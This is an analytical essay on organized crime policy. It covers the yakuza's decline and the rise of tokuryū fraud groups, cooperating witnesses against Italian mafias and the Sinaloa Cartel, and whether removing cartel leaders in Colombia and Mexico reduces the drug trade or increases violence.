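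At the latest rate of decline, about 6 percent a year, the yakuza would still have more than 8,000 members and associates in 2036 and about 1,000 around 2070. The decline has slowed since the 2010s, possibly because a small, steady number of recruits keeps arriving, or because the men most willing to leave went first. The membership total fits both explanations, but yearly figures for new recruits would help to tell them apart.

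### Tokuryū and the replacement of the yakuza

As the yakuza shrank, Japanese police began to worry about criminal groups they named *tokuryū*, from the Japanese for "anonymous" and "fluid." Organizers recruit people through social media for a fraud or a robbery, and the groups often break up afterward. Many recruits don't know who is giving the orders. According to The Japan Times (2025), of the 10,105 people police arrested over tokuryū crimes in 2024, about 40 percent had joined through social media, and only 1,011 were ringleaders or had given instructions.

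Police took action against 12,178 people over tokuryū in 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025* (2026). Nippon.com reports 6,679 arrests, up from the year before, apparently using a narrower definition. Police link telephone fraud, romance scams and fake investments on social media mainly to tokuryū. Losses from these crimes rose 1.6-fold in 2025 to a record 324.1 billion yen, according to Adnkronos' *Crimes in Japan Up 4.9 pct for 4th Year of Rise* (2026).

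The exclusion ordinances may have contributed to this. Kamada's *Enforcement against Organized Crime Fosters Illegal Markets* again used the ordinances' different starting dates and found that the ordinances increased revenue from organized fraud. The effect was larger in regions where no single syndicate was dominant. A yakuza who can no longer collect from bars has a reason to take up telephone fraud, which doesn't require an office or a known name. A former member may have few alternatives, because many contracts treat him as a gangster for five years after he quits.

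The yakuza are also involved in the new groups. The police agency believes that some syndicates have taken control of tokuryū groups, and that other tokuryū groups use the syndicates' power and networks to make money. Core members include current and former yakuza, former motorcycle gang members and people from foreign gangs. A criminologist quoted by the Taipei Times argues that the crackdowns pushed young people who might once have joined a syndicate toward tokuryū.

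Tokuryū seem to have partly replaced the yakuza. The police dealt with about 19,500 yakuza and tokuryū suspects in 2025, even using the larger count for tokuryū, compared with 22,495 yakuza arrests in 2014. The comparison can't show that there are fewer criminals overall, because the 2014 number leaves out fraudsters with no yakuza ties and anonymous groups are harder to catch. Online fraud has also grown in countries that never had yakuza or exclusion ordinances, so some of Japan's increase would probably have happened anyway.

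The methods that worked on the yakuza are hard to use against tokuryū groups. The authorities can't designate a group that has no name, and a bank can't refuse its members an account if nobody knows who they are. RICO's definition of an enterprise is broad enough to include a loose group, but prosecutors would still have to find the organizers behind the recruits. The loose structure also limits the criminals, because a group that breaks up after each job can't easily guarantee other people's deals, tax a neighborhood or build the kind of reputation the yakuza relied on.

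To measure replacement, researchers would need to follow the yakuza who quit in a given year and compare their later arrest rate for fraud with that of similar men who were never members. They would also need the histories of young tokuryū recruits. If most come from the places and backgrounds the syndicates once recruited from, the ordinances mainly changed which groups such men join. If most are students and indebted workers whom no syndicate would have accepted, tokuryū are largely a new problem, and the yakuza's decline is closer to a real reduction in organized crime.

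## Whether cooperating witnesses can break a secret organization

A tokuryū recruit who has never met his boss can tell the police little about him, but a Sicilian mafioso works with the same men for decades and could send many of them to prison. The Mafia relies on omertà, its rule of silence toward the authorities, to keep him from talking. Since the 1960s, the United States and Italy have tried to break that rule with cooperating witnesses, members who testify against their group in return for leniency or protection.

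### When a member talks

Mafiosi present omertà as a matter of honor, but silence can also be the selfish choice. An arrested man does better by talking if

(1 − *d*)*S* + *R* < *qS*

where *S* is the sentence for his crimes, *d* is the discount for testifying, *R* is the expected cost of reprisals, measured in years of prison, and *q* is the chance that a court convicts him if he stays silent. The left side is the cost of talking, which includes a sentence because he has to confess. The right side is the cost of silence.

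Suppose the sentence is 20 years and testifying halves it. A member who stays silent has a 20 percent chance of conviction if nobody testifies against him and a 90 percent chance if another member does. He considers a reprisal against himself or his family as bad as 40 years in prison. He thinks the chance of reprisal if he testifies is 40 percent without state protection and 5 percent with it, so *R* is 16 years without protection and two years with it.

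| Chance that another member talks | Cost of silence | Cost of talking, with protection | Cost of talking, without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 years | 12 years | 26 years |
| 25% | 7.5 years | 12 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 12 years | 26 years |
| 75% | 14.5 years | 12 years | 26 years |
| 100% | 18 years | 12 years | 26 years |

Without protection, a member should stay silent whatever the others do. With protection, he should talk if he thinks there is more than a 57 percent chance that another member will testify. A discount of three-quarters would lower that threshold to 21 percent. A protected member therefore does best by doing what he expects the others to do, so a group can keep its secrets for decades and then lose them quickly.

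One defection can be enough to break a secret organization. Suppose police arrest five members of the Mafia. Each expects four years in prison if he stays silent, and each new witness adds three years for the men still silent. The five would talk only to avoid sentences longer than 5, 6, 9, 12 and 15 years respectively, depending on how exposed their families are. At first, nobody talks. Then the Mafia kills the first man's brother, and the first man is so angry that he would now talk to avoid any sentence longer than three years. Once he testifies, the others face seven years, so the second man talks. The remaining men then face ten years, so the third man talks, and soon all five have. If the third man's threshold had been 11 years instead of nine, only the first two would have talked.

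Later witnesses may also have less to offer. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) models a boss with two subordinates who each get only half the usual sentence reduction if both testify, which makes the second less willing to testify after the first. The state should offer larger reductions when the two subordinates' evidence is much stronger together than separately.

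But leniency also makes recruiting cheaper for the boss, because a recruit who can trade testimony for a shorter sentence has less to fear from joining and will accept lower pay. In the model, some leniency is still always worthwhile because it makes the boss easier to convict. The best sentence reduction is larger for groups whose members are very loyal or face severe reprisals, and the state may even have to pay those members to testify.

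### How the witness programs arose

In 1963 Joseph Valachi, a member of the Genovese family, described the American Mafia's families and initiation ritual to a US Senate subcommittee. He was already in prison and believed his boss had ordered his death. His testimony led directly to few convictions, but it made the organization much harder to deny. In 1970 Congress authorized federal witness protection in the act that included RICO. The US Marshals Service relocates witnesses and their families, gives them new names and helps them find work. It has protected more than 19,000 people since 1971.

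Italy had nothing similar in 1973, when Leonardo Vitale became the first mafioso to cooperate with the authorities. According to *Collaboratori e testimoni di giustizia* (2020), a report by Italy's parliamentary antimafia commission, people dismissed him as mentally ill and the Mafia eventually killed him.

Without insiders to testify, Italian prosecutors had won few convictions. Acconcia and colleagues describe three large trials of the late 1960s. One, over heroin trafficking, ended with no convictions. In another, the court convicted 10 of 114 defendants, and in the third, the court acquitted all 64, who came from the town of Corleone.

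Tommaso Buscetta began cooperating in 1984, after Brazil extradited him to Italy. He was on the losing side of a Mafia war in which the faction from Corleone had killed two of his sons. He told the magistrate Giovanni Falcone how a Commission of leading mafiosi made important decisions and settled disputes. Prosecutors could then argue that Cosa Nostra was a single organization whose leaders were responsible for crimes committed on its behalf. Salvatore Contorno, who had also fought the Corleone faction, began cooperating within months of Buscetta.

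Their evidence was central to the maxi-trial, which opened in Palermo in February 1986. When the trial ended in December 1987, the court had convicted 360 of 474 defendants, though some accounts give 338 convictions. It sentenced 19 of them to life and the others to a total of 2,665 years. The witnesses don't deserve all the credit for the improvement since the 1960s, when mafia association was not yet a crime.

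Few mafiosi followed Buscetta's example until 1991, when Italy passed a law protecting witnesses and another reducing their sentences. Judges could replace a life sentence with 12 to 20 years and cut other sentences by a third to a half. A 2001 law gave witnesses six months to reveal everything important they knew. It also required them to serve at least a quarter of their sentence, or ten years of a life sentence, before they could leave prison.

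In 2018 Italy's witness protection program covered 1,189 former members and 4,586 of their relatives, according to Sparaciari's *pentiti, in aumento i collaboratori di giustizia provenienti dalla 'ndrangheta*. A witness typically received 1,000 to 1,500 euros a month, plus 500 euros for each dependent, and the state paid his rent and medical bills. By the end of 2024, it had shrunk to 707 witnesses and 2,134 relatives, according to the Ministero dell'Interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione nei confronti dei collaboratori* (2025). The smaller total doesn't mean that mafiosi have stopped coming forward, since that year the program provisionally admitted 71 witnesses while ending protection for 207, including 48 who had broken its rules.

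### What changed in Italy after 1991

Acconcia and colleagues tested whether the 1991 program reduced mafia crime and helped prosecutors. Police recorded 719 mafia murders in 1991, the most in the data, and 119 in 2007. Other murders in regions with little mafia activity did not follow this pattern, and robberies of banks and post offices increased during the 1990s. Mafia murders rose and fell similarly in Naples, Caserta, Catania and Reggio Calabria, where different groups operate, so the end of a single mafia war is unlikely to explain the decline.

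But the state's 1992 crackdown on Cosa Nostra came soon after the program began, and we can't separate their effects using the murder figures. Mafias may also have learned to avoid fighting. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Italy's anti-mafia agency, they increasingly cooperate instead of waging turf wars, so murders could fall even as drug trafficking increases.

Comparing prosecutions provides better evidence. Italy offered the sentence discounts for mafia association but not for ordinary criminal association. Prosecutors usually learn of crimes from police reports, but cooperating witnesses speak to them directly. So if witnesses are revealing new crimes, prosecutions should rise relative to police reports.

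In the provinces of Sicily, Calabria, Campania and Puglia, prosecutions per police report rose by 0.116 a year for mafia association between 1993 and 2005, compared with 0.029 for ordinary criminal association. Over 12 years, that adds up to about 1.4 more prosecutions per report for mafia cases and 0.35 for the others. The provincial data begin two years after the program did, so they can't show whether mafia prosecutions were already rising faster before it. National data go back to 1988 and show a jump in 1992, but the crackdown also happened that year.

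Acconcia and colleagues also tested whether mafiosi talk less where they expect an acquittal, as the payoff formula predicts. In the ten judicial districts with the most serious mafia problems, a 10-percentage-point rise in the acquittal rate went with about 0.9 fewer new witnesses per district per year between 2000 and 2007. Witnesses also lower the acquittal rate by helping to convict others, so the researchers used earlier bribery convictions to isolate changes in how well the courts worked. This raised the estimated drop to 2.6 witnesses, but bribery convictions predicted acquittals only moderately well. Across a wider group of 17 districts, the relationship was small and could be due to chance.

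In the same study, mafias with more witnesses per person prosecuted also had more bosses arrested per person prosecuted. This is weak evidence that witnesses help catch bosses, because it compares only three groups and both rates have the same denominator. A group with few prosecutions would score high on both even if witnesses had no effect on the capture of bosses.

Taken together, the study makes a fairly good case that witnesses helped prosecutors, but it can't tell us how much crime they prevented.

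### The 'Ndrangheta and family ties

The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in southern Italy, produced fewer witnesses. Of the 833 former members in the program at the end of 2008, 101 had informed on the 'Ndrangheta, compared with 239 on the Sicilian Mafia and 294 on the Camorra, the groups around Naples. The usual explanation is that the 'Ndrangheta recruits among blood relatives, so a man who testifies may have to send his father or brothers to prison. If the man in the earlier example found that as bad as another ten years in prison, talking would be as bad for him as 22 years in prison, even with protection. He would stay silent even if he were sure someone else would talk.

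But the raw numbers exaggerate the contrast. Between 1995 and 2005, the 'Ndrangheta had about 27 protected witnesses for every 100 people prosecuted for mafia association, compared with 25 for the Sicilian Mafia and 20 for the Camorra. Courts in Calabria convicted 547 people of this crime between 1982 and 2001, while Sicilian courts convicted 2,124. So the 'Ndrangheta may have had fewer witnesses partly because fewer of its members faced prison. The causation could also run the other way, since it is hard to charge members whom nobody has identified.

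Family loyalty also protects the 'Ndrangheta less reliably than it once did. Sparaciari reports that the program included 176 former members in 2018, and that the interior ministry had noticed an increase in their cooperation.

While witnesses were exposing Cosa Nostra, the 'Ndrangheta became Italy's leading cocaine trafficking group. Italy's deputy police chief calls it a global cocaine broker with a presence in at least 85 countries, according to LaC News24's *’Ndrangheta in 85 Paesi con un esercito di 137mila “soldati”*. The anti-mafia agency's report on late 2025 found that most of the money it launders still came from cocaine, according to Il Vibonese's *La 'Ndrangheta nemico globale*. Claims that it controls most of Europe's cocaine are hard to check.

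The 'Ndrangheta's reputation for silence may have helped it overtake Cosa Nostra, because a Colombian supplier would rather deal with people who are unlikely to testify against him. But the 'Ndrangheta also had ransom money to invest, relatives abroad and influence around Gioia Tauro, a large container port in Calabria, so it might have overtaken Cosa Nostra even without the witness program.

### False testimony, leniency and revenge

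A man facing 20 years in prison has a reason to testify whether or not he knows anything useful. In the 1980s, members of the Camorra accused Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, of dealing drugs. A court sentenced him to ten years in 1985, but an appeals court acquitted him the next year. Vincenzo Scarantino later gave a false account of the bombing that killed Paolo Borsellino, which led to life sentences for several men. His account was discredited after another mafioso, Gaspare Spatuzza, began cooperating in 2008 and admitted stealing the car used for the bomb.

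Witnesses can also take back what they said. In 1996 Annunziatino Romeo told prosecutors in detail about his work for an 'Ndrangheta clan, but now denies everything in court, according to Corriere della Calabria's *‘Ndrangheta, massoneria e dossieraggi* (2026). Judges can reduce these risks by requiring independent evidence, such as bank records or a weapon found where the witness said it would be. A second witness is less useful if the two share an enemy or had a chance to agree on a story.

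The most useful witnesses have often committed terrible crimes. Salvatore Gravano admitted a role in 19 murders and received a five-year sentence after helping convict his boss, John Gotti. Giovanni Brusca, who set off the bomb that killed Falcone, later cooperated and left prison in 2021 after 25 years. Victims' families can reasonably see such sentences as unjust. Prosecutors accept them because few people outside the mafia can describe how a boss ordered a murder.

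Brusca was also responsible for one of the worst reprisals against a witness. In 1993 mafiosi kidnapped Giuseppe Di Matteo, the 12-year-old son of a man who had begun to testify. They held him for more than two years to make his father retract his testimony, and Brusca then had him killed. Italy protects about three relatives for every former member because the Mafia could still make this threat if only the witness were protected.

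Protection can be hard to live with. Federica Angeli, a journalist who testified about a shooting near Rome, told El Correo Gallego's *Vivir bajo escolta* (2026) that her first official car didn't have room for both her guards and her children. She argued with officials for three months before she could take her children to school. Linked public databases are also making new identities harder to manage, so Italy's Ministero dell'Interno wants to update the 1993 rules on them.

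### Plea deals with the Sinaloa Cartel

The United States has used the same method against the Sinaloa Cartel. Vicente Zambada Niebla, son of co-founder Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada, pleaded guilty to drug trafficking in 2013 and testified against the other co-founder, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. In 2019 Zambada Niebla received a 15-year sentence and Guzmán received life. According to *How Mexico's 'El Mayo' went from feared cartel boss to life imprisonment* (Amaya, Torres and Santana, 2026), many other defendants also cooperated in return for shorter sentences, which helped convict Guzmán.

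In July 2024 one of Guzmán's sons, Joaquín Guzmán López, lured Zambada into an ambush and flew him to Texas, where US agents arrested both men. The US attorney in Brooklyn said Guzmán López would get no credit for the kidnapping. *A kidnapping, a capture and a life sentence* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, cites sources who said he had been under pressure to surrender. Guzmán López and his brother Ovidio pleaded guilty in 2025.

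Zambada pleaded guilty in August 2025, after prosecutors had ruled out the death penalty, according to CBS News' *Cartel boss Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada gets life in U.S. prison* (2026). He received a life sentence in July 2026, and the court ordered him to forfeit $15 billion. His lawyer had said the deal did not require him to cooperate. A boss at his level has few superiors to testify against, so prosecutors have less reason to offer him a much shorter sentence. In Italy, Riina and Bernardo Provenzano never cooperated, although both faced life in prison.

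Cooperation can also help one faction defeat another. Buscetta and Contorno testified against the men who had beaten them in a Mafia war, and Guzmán López delivered his family's main rival to the Americans. The state may get excellent evidence against one faction while a rival faction takes over its business.

### How to tell a weaker group from less crime

As with the American families, researchers could judge whether witnesses have damaged an organization by its recruitment, its income and the time it takes to replace jailed leaders. To find out whether witnesses have reduced organized crime overall, they would also have to count what other groups gained. If Cosa Nostra lost 100 million euros a year from cocaine and the 'Ndrangheta gained 90 million, a study of Sicily alone would greatly overstate the benefit. If witnesses had reduced the whole cocaine trade, cocaine should have become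 scarcer or more expensive in Italy after they came forward.

Extortion should be harder for another group to take over, because collecting from a shop in Palermo requires men and a reputation there. Researchers could compare neighborhoods where a witness exposed the local Mafia family with similar neighborhoods where nobody talked. They would need to ask shopkeepers, before and several years after the arrests, whether and how much they pay for protection. If payments fell and stayed low, the witness had reduced extortion, not just changed who collected it.

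## Whether destroying a cartel reduces the trade or moves it

Colombia destroyed its two largest drug trafficking organizations in the 1990s, the Medellín cartel and then the Cali cartel. If the cocaine trade had depended on them, much less cocaine should have reached the United States afterward. Mexico later targeted its own cartel leaders, and researchers have tried to measure the effects.

### How Colombia broke the Medellín and Cali cartels

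The Medellín cartel was a loose alliance of traffickers, and the state removed its leaders over about seven years. Colombia extradited Carlos Lehder in 1987, and police killed Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha in 1989. The three Ochoa brothers surrendered in the winter of 1990–91, after the government promised not to extradite traffickers who confessed. Pablo Escobar surrendered in June 1991, on the day a constitutional assembly voted to ban extradition. He kept running his business from his own comfortable prison and escaped in July 1992, when the government tried to move him.

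A police unit called the Search Bloc hunted Pablo Escobar for 16 months with American intelligence and training. Los Pepes, a vigilante group with money from Cali traffickers, killed his associates and burned his properties. Police shot Escobar dead in Medellín on 2 December 1993. By then his men had killed hundreds of police officers, as well as many civilians in a terror campaign against extradition. The hunt also strengthened some of his enemies. Members of Los Pepes included Don Berna, who later united Medellín's combos (street gangs), and founders of the paramilitary groups that spread across Colombia later in the decade.

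The Cali cartel relied more on bribery than on violence. Its money helped pay for Ernesto Samper's presidential campaign in 1994, and the scandal, along with American pressure, gave his government a strong reason to act against the cartel. The police chief, Rosso José Serrano, dismissed thousands of officers, many of them for suspected corruption. Between June and August 1995 police captured three of the cartel's four main leaders, including the brothers Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela. The fourth surrendered in September 1996. Far fewer people died than in the campaign against Escobar. But according to US prosecutors, the brothers stayed involved in trafficking from prison until Colombia extradited them in 2004 and 2005.

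### Where the trade went

Smaller Colombian groups, many based in the countryside north of Cali, took over much of the exporting. The FARC guerrillas and the paramilitaries, which had taxed coca farmers and laboratories, moved further into the business and used the money to fight each other and the state.

Mexican traffickers, who had carried cocaine across the US border for Colombians for a fee, gained the most. From around the late 1980s they increasingly took their payment in cocaine, sometimes as much as half the load. Suppose a carrier moves a metric ton for $2,000 a kilogram and earns $2 million. If he instead keeps half the load and sells it in the United States for $15,000 a kilogram, he earns $7.5 million. He needs his own buyers there, and selling to them puts him in competition with the Colombians who hired him.

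Cocaine smuggling began shifting to Mexico before the Colombian cartels fell. The United States increased its patrols around Florida and the Caribbean in the early 1980s, and traffickers began sending more cocaine through Mexico while the Medellín cartel was at its strongest. By a common estimate, about half of the cocaine bound for the United States already passed through Mexico in 1991, two years before Escobar died. The share had reached about 90 percent by the mid-2000s. Caribbean enforcement therefore probably explains much of the early shift, and the cartels' collapse can have contributed only to the later part. Truck traffic across the border also grew quickly after the North American free trade agreement took effect in 1994, which would have drawn smugglers to Mexico in any case.

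The collapse may have had more effect on who owned the cocaine. A few large Mexican groups now dealt with many small Colombian exporters, none of which could easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. That would have let the Mexican groups demand better terms, but they began taking payment in cocaine too early for this to be the whole explanation.

### Whether the supply of cocaine fell

UN estimates put the coca crop of Colombia, Peru and Bolivia at about 212,000 hectares in 1990 and 221,000 in 2000. Colombia's crop quadrupled, from about 40,000 hectares to 163,000, in the decade when the country destroyed its two largest cartels. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) cites evidence that eradication in Peru and Bolivia pushed the crop into Colombia in the 1990s. Eradication in Colombia then pushed it back in the 2000s, with little change in the total.

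Cocaine prices need adjusting for purity, because dealers can dilute the drug instead of charging more. A $100 gram costs $125 per pure gram if it is 80 percent pure, and $200 if it is 50 percent pure. On this measure, the American street price fell by roughly four-fifths between the early 1980s and the early 2000s. It rose around 1990 and again in 1995, and purity dipped, but these changes were temporary. The Cali arrests came in 1995, but Peru's air force also stepped up its attacks that year on planes carrying coca paste to Colombia, so the arrests may not have caused the price rise.

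Lower prices can also result from weaker demand, and the number of American cocaine users had fallen since the mid-1980s. But if the cartels' destruction had caused a lasting shortage, the crop should have shrunk or the price should have stayed up, and neither happened. Supply might have grown faster if the cartels had survived. Even so, the Colombian record is good evidence that a state can destroy the leading firms in this trade without making cocaine scarce for long.

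### Why removing a leader can start a war

The kingpin strategy, enforcement aimed at capturing or killing leaders, became central to Mexican policy under President Felipe Calderón. In March 2009 his government published a list of 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. That was twice as many kingpins as the previous two administrations had captured, according to Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*. (The first author is Gabriela Calderón, an economist, not the president.)

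They describe four ways in which removing a leader could increase violence. His lieutenants may fight over his job, and rival cartels may attack while the cartel is weak. Local cells that no longer answer to anyone may turn to kidnapping and extortion. The cartel may also attack the state, either to deter further action against it or to get a rival blamed for the attack.

Whether a rival attacks a weakened cartel depends on how much the weakness improves his odds. Suppose taking over a border crossing would be worth $100 million to a rival and a war for it would cost him $40 million. With a 30 percent chance of winning, he would lose $10 million on average, so he stays away. If police arrest the other cartel's leader and the rival's chance rises to 60 percent, he would gain $20 million on average, so he attacks. The weakened cartel could offer him part of the crossing's income to keep the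 peace, but he has no reason to trust that it will keep paying once it recovers, and no court will enforce the deal.

### Homicides after captures in Mexico

Some of President Calderón's officials argued that the government sent forces to places where violence was already rising, so Gabriela Calderón and colleagues had to separate the effect of a capture from the trend before it. They recorded 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed between December 2006 and December 2010. They compared each affected municipality with a weighted average of places with no captures, choosing the weights to match its past homicides. For example, if one place had 10 killings a month and another had 20, an equal mix of the two would match a municipality with 15.

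Death certificates don't record who belonged to a cartel, so the researchers used killings of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for killings between cartels. Monthly homicides changed as follows after a leader was removed, compared with the matched places. An asterisk marks estimates that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Victims | First six months | Months 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39, same municipality | +36.5%* | +19.4% |
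| Everyone else, same municipality | +34.0%* | +33.6% |
| Men aged 15–39, neighboring municipalities | −1.9% | −4.0% |
| Everyone else, neighboring municipalities | +12.3% | +29.9%* |

The comparisons showed no upward trend before the captures, which makes it less likely that rising violence led police to make them. The estimates are imprecise because only 13 municipalities lost a leader, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 36.5 percent estimate runs from about 7 to 75 percent. For victims other than young men, the estimate for the second six months is as large as for the first but less certain, so the results don't show that violence returned to normal after six months. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened.

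The later rise among "everyone else" in neighboring places fits the idea that undisciplined cells turned on residents. But that category also includes women and older men who worked for cartels, so it is an imperfect measure of harm to bystanders.

*Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence* (Lindo and Padilla-Romo, 2015) also compared homicides before and after captures, using new data on where each cartel operated. It found a large and lasting rise in homicides in the municipality of capture and a smaller rise elsewhere. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, most of the effect fell on working-age men, and domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which makes a general breakdown of local life a less likely explanation. Lindo and Padilla-Romo also found that the first major military operations of the drug war did not raise homicides by themselves,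 so the captures seem to have mattered more than the arrival of troops.

In *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, the political scientist Brian Phillips argues that losing a leader should weaken a criminal group and reduce violence for a time, but that violence should rise later as the group breaks up and new ones appear. His results for Mexican cartels broadly supported this. They are hard to reconcile with the immediate rise that Calderón and colleagues found, unless the effect depends on the kind of target. An overview of the research by the Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that removing mid-level leaders may reduce violence briefly and that killing leaders leads to more violence than arresting them. The data of Calderón and colleagues included more than six lieutenants for every leader, so an average over all captures would mostly reflect the lieutenants.

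### Crackdowns and diverted routes

Dell studied crackdowns more generally. Mayors from the National Action Party (PAN), President Calderón's party, were more likely to support his campaign against the cartels. Dell compared towns where the PAN narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost, after elections between 2007 and 2010. These towns should be much alike, whereas towns that elect a PAN mayor by a wide margin may differ from others in many ways.

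Places where the PAN had narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides per 100,000 people each year than places where it had narrowly lost. Such killings rose to 5.5 times their earlier level where the party had won, and doubled where it had lost. More than 85 percent of all drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in the places that were probably most valuable to them. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Calderón and colleagues object that it has no direct measure of what the government did. But Dell shows that clashes between police and criminals increased after PAN mayors took office, which is at least indirect evidence of a crackdown.

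She then tested whether the drugs went elsewhere. In her model, traffickers take the easiest route along Mexico's roads from where they produce drugs to the US border, and a narrow PAN victory makes a municipality harder to cross. If the direct road takes 10 hours and a detour takes 12, traffickers will take the detour once a crackdown adds the equivalent of three hours to the direct road. Elections happened at different times in different places, so the model predicts which other municipalities should gain a route, and when.

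When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent. Dell had not used seizures to predict the routes, so this is an independent test of the model. The chance of at least one drug-related homicide in a month also rose there, from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. That increase is much smaller than in the places that cracked down, which suggests that most of the added killing came from fights over territory where traffickers had been weakened.

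The 18 percent doesn't measure how much of the trade survived. If a crackdown closes a road that carried 100 kilograms, seizures could rise on the detour whether 30 kilograms or all 100 moved there. Dell declined to estimate the share that moved because she would have had to make assumptions about drug production and seizure rates that she thought might not hold. She thinks the drug war is unlikely to have caused a large, lasting fall in drug use, and notes that sales of Mexican heroin in the United States rose during the campaign. But President Calderón's government eradicated fewer drug crops and seized less cocaine than its predecessor, so its campaign was a poor test of whether enforcement aimed at the drugs themselves could have reduced supply.

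### The Sinaloa Cartel's war since 2024

In July 2024, Joaquín Guzmán López delivered Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada to US authorities. On 9 September, war broke out between Zambada's faction, Los Mayos, and Los Chapitos, the faction led by El Chapo's sons. Official figures in Expansión Política's *“Los Chapitos” vs. “Los Mayitos”* (2026) show 82 homicides in the state of Sinaloa in August 2024, 144 in September and 187 in October. The monthly number has since fallen but remains above its prewar level.

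Uno TV's *Cifras de la muerte* (2026) gives 3,724 homicides for the first two years, or about 155 a month, and other counts reach 3,900. Infobae's *Chapos contra Mayos, la guerra más prolongada y sanguinaria* (2026) reports that state prosecutors had opened files on 3,889 missing people by June 2026. One group of relatives searching for the missing has a higher count, about 6,000, because some families are afraid to report a disappearance.

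The state arrested 3,924 people in those two years, but the top leaders of both factions stayed free, according to El Punto Crítico's *Cumple dos años guerra en Cártel de Sinaloa* (2026). Miguel Calderón of a Sinaloa citizens' security council told the Associated Press that the groups made up for arrests by recruiting younger and younger people (ABC News, *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt*, 2026). The arrests may still have helped reduce the killings, which the head of a Culiacán civic group told Expansión Política became fewer and more selective in the second year because one faction had gained the upper hand and many commanders were dead or in custody.

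Zambada's removal probably started the war, but the way it happened may have mattered as much as the vacancy it left. His partners' family betrayed him, so his followers had someone to take revenge on. David Mora of the International Crisis Group observes in El Español's *Sinaloa, dos años bajo el fuego* (2026) that the state's worst violence of the past two decades came when the cartel's members fought each other. An arrest can also end a war, at least when it settles who has won. An earlier internal fight, which followed El Chapo's last capture in Mexico in 2016, ended in May 2017 when police arrested the leader of one side.

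### The Jalisco cartel after El Mencho

On 22 February 2026 Mexican special forces raided a country club in Tapalpa, Jalisco, where Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, "El Mencho," was staying. They wounded him badly, and he died on the flight to Mexico City. His men blocked roads, burned vehicles and attacked military posts. According to Infobae's *De la caída de “El Jardinero” a la captura de “El R1”* (2026), one of his closest associates offered 20,000 pesos for each soldier killed, and soldiers killed the associate the same day. The violence reached 20 states and left more than 70 people dead, but it lasted only a few days.

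Some observers expected the Jalisco New Generation Cartel to struggle without its founder, El Mencho. In The Independent's *What to know about the killing of a powerful cartel leader*, former DEA official Mike Vigil compared him to a dictator who controlled everything. Six months after his death, analysts saw no internal war. WTOP News' *Desde la muerte del “Mencho”, el Cartel Jalisco Nueva Generación* (2026) quotes Victoria Dittmar of the research organization InSight Crime as saying that regional leaders had long made most decisions about illicit markets, violence and alliances. *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"* (Corona, 2026) reports that Mexico's security minister gave a similar explanation in June.

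Calderón and colleagues predicted that decentralized groups would be less vulnerable to losing a leader, and the Jalisco cartel fits that prediction. But the Sinaloa Cartel was also decentralized, and it split. Jalisco's regional bosses, though, seem to have had separate territories and, as far as anyone knows, no betrayal to avenge.

The calm may not be complete. Cera Díaz's *Sacuden al CJNG y rearman mando* cites intelligence sources who described disputes between the new leader, Juan Carlos Valencia González, and another commander. Infobae's *Sin fragmentarse pero con un debilitamiento estructural* (2026) says the US advisory council whose report found no large-scale breakup also noted that the cartel had made no large attack or territorial advance since February. But Horrell's *Violence in Zacatecas, Mexico Surges as CJNG and Mayiza Clash* (2026) reports that in September authorities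 suspected the cartel of a car bombing in Zacatecas, where it is fighting Los Mayos. Most of its criminal business has continued.

The strategy may not have caused the 39.6 percent fall in Jalisco's homicides, since UA.News reports a similar fall of 40.5 percent in neighboring Michoacán. The cartel operates in both states, so its losses could explain both figures, but so could a wider decline in homicide. The fall in Jalisco also doesn't refute the earlier studies, which measured changes in single municipalities, because a state's total can fall while homicides rise in some of them.

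### The arrest of Fausto Isidro Meza Flores

On 20 November 2026, 361 troops with 14 aircraft captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, "El Chapo Isidro," in Guasave, Sinaloa. Diario Libre's *¿Quién es el "Chapo Isidro" y cómo fue el operativo* (2026) reports that gunmen tried to free him and that 16 suspects and four soldiers died. He rose in the Beltrán Leyva organization, which broke away from the Sinaloa Cartel in 2008. He later built his own group and allied it with Los Mayos. Noroeste's *ICE destaca colaboración con México en captura de ‘El Chapo’ Isidro* (2026) reports that authorities had detained and released him four times between 2011 and 2015. US prosecutors accuse him of drug trafficking and narcoterrorism, and he is presumed innocent.

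It is too early to judge the effect of his arrest. The kingpin studies imply that killings in Guasave should rise over the next six months, especially if Los Chapitos or local rivals see a chance to take his routes. Troops also captured his alleged second-in-command, which could slow the succession.

### Whether smaller groups are less dangerous

Even if the trade continues, defenders of the kingpin strategy can argue that breaking up large cartels protects the state. Suppose a ban on extradition would be worth $200 million a year to all traffickers together, and a campaign of bribes and bombs to get one would cost $50 million. A cartel with 80 percent of the trade would gain $160 million a year, so it has a reason to pay. A group with 5 percent would gain $10 million and would rather let someone else pay. Twenty such groups could share the cost, but each would be tempted to hold back, and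 no court would make them contribute.

Colombia's experience partly supports this. No trafficker since Escobar has waged a comparable campaign of terror against the national government. But drug money helped the FARC and the paramilitaries grow much stronger in the late 1990s, and they also seriously threatened the state. Both had political and military aims that ordinary traffickers lack, so breaking up the cartels may have helped the state against traffickers while leaving more money to its armed opponents.

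In Mexico, fragments of broken cartels have sometimes grown into large cartels themselves. The Jalisco cartel formed from the remnants of an older group, and within about five years it had shot down a military helicopter. If breaking up a cartel gives the state ten years before another becomes as dangerous, the strategy could still be worthwhile, but the state would have to keep repeating it. A small group that can't bribe a minister can still bribe a local police chief and extort shopkeepers, so residents may be worse off even if the national government is safer.

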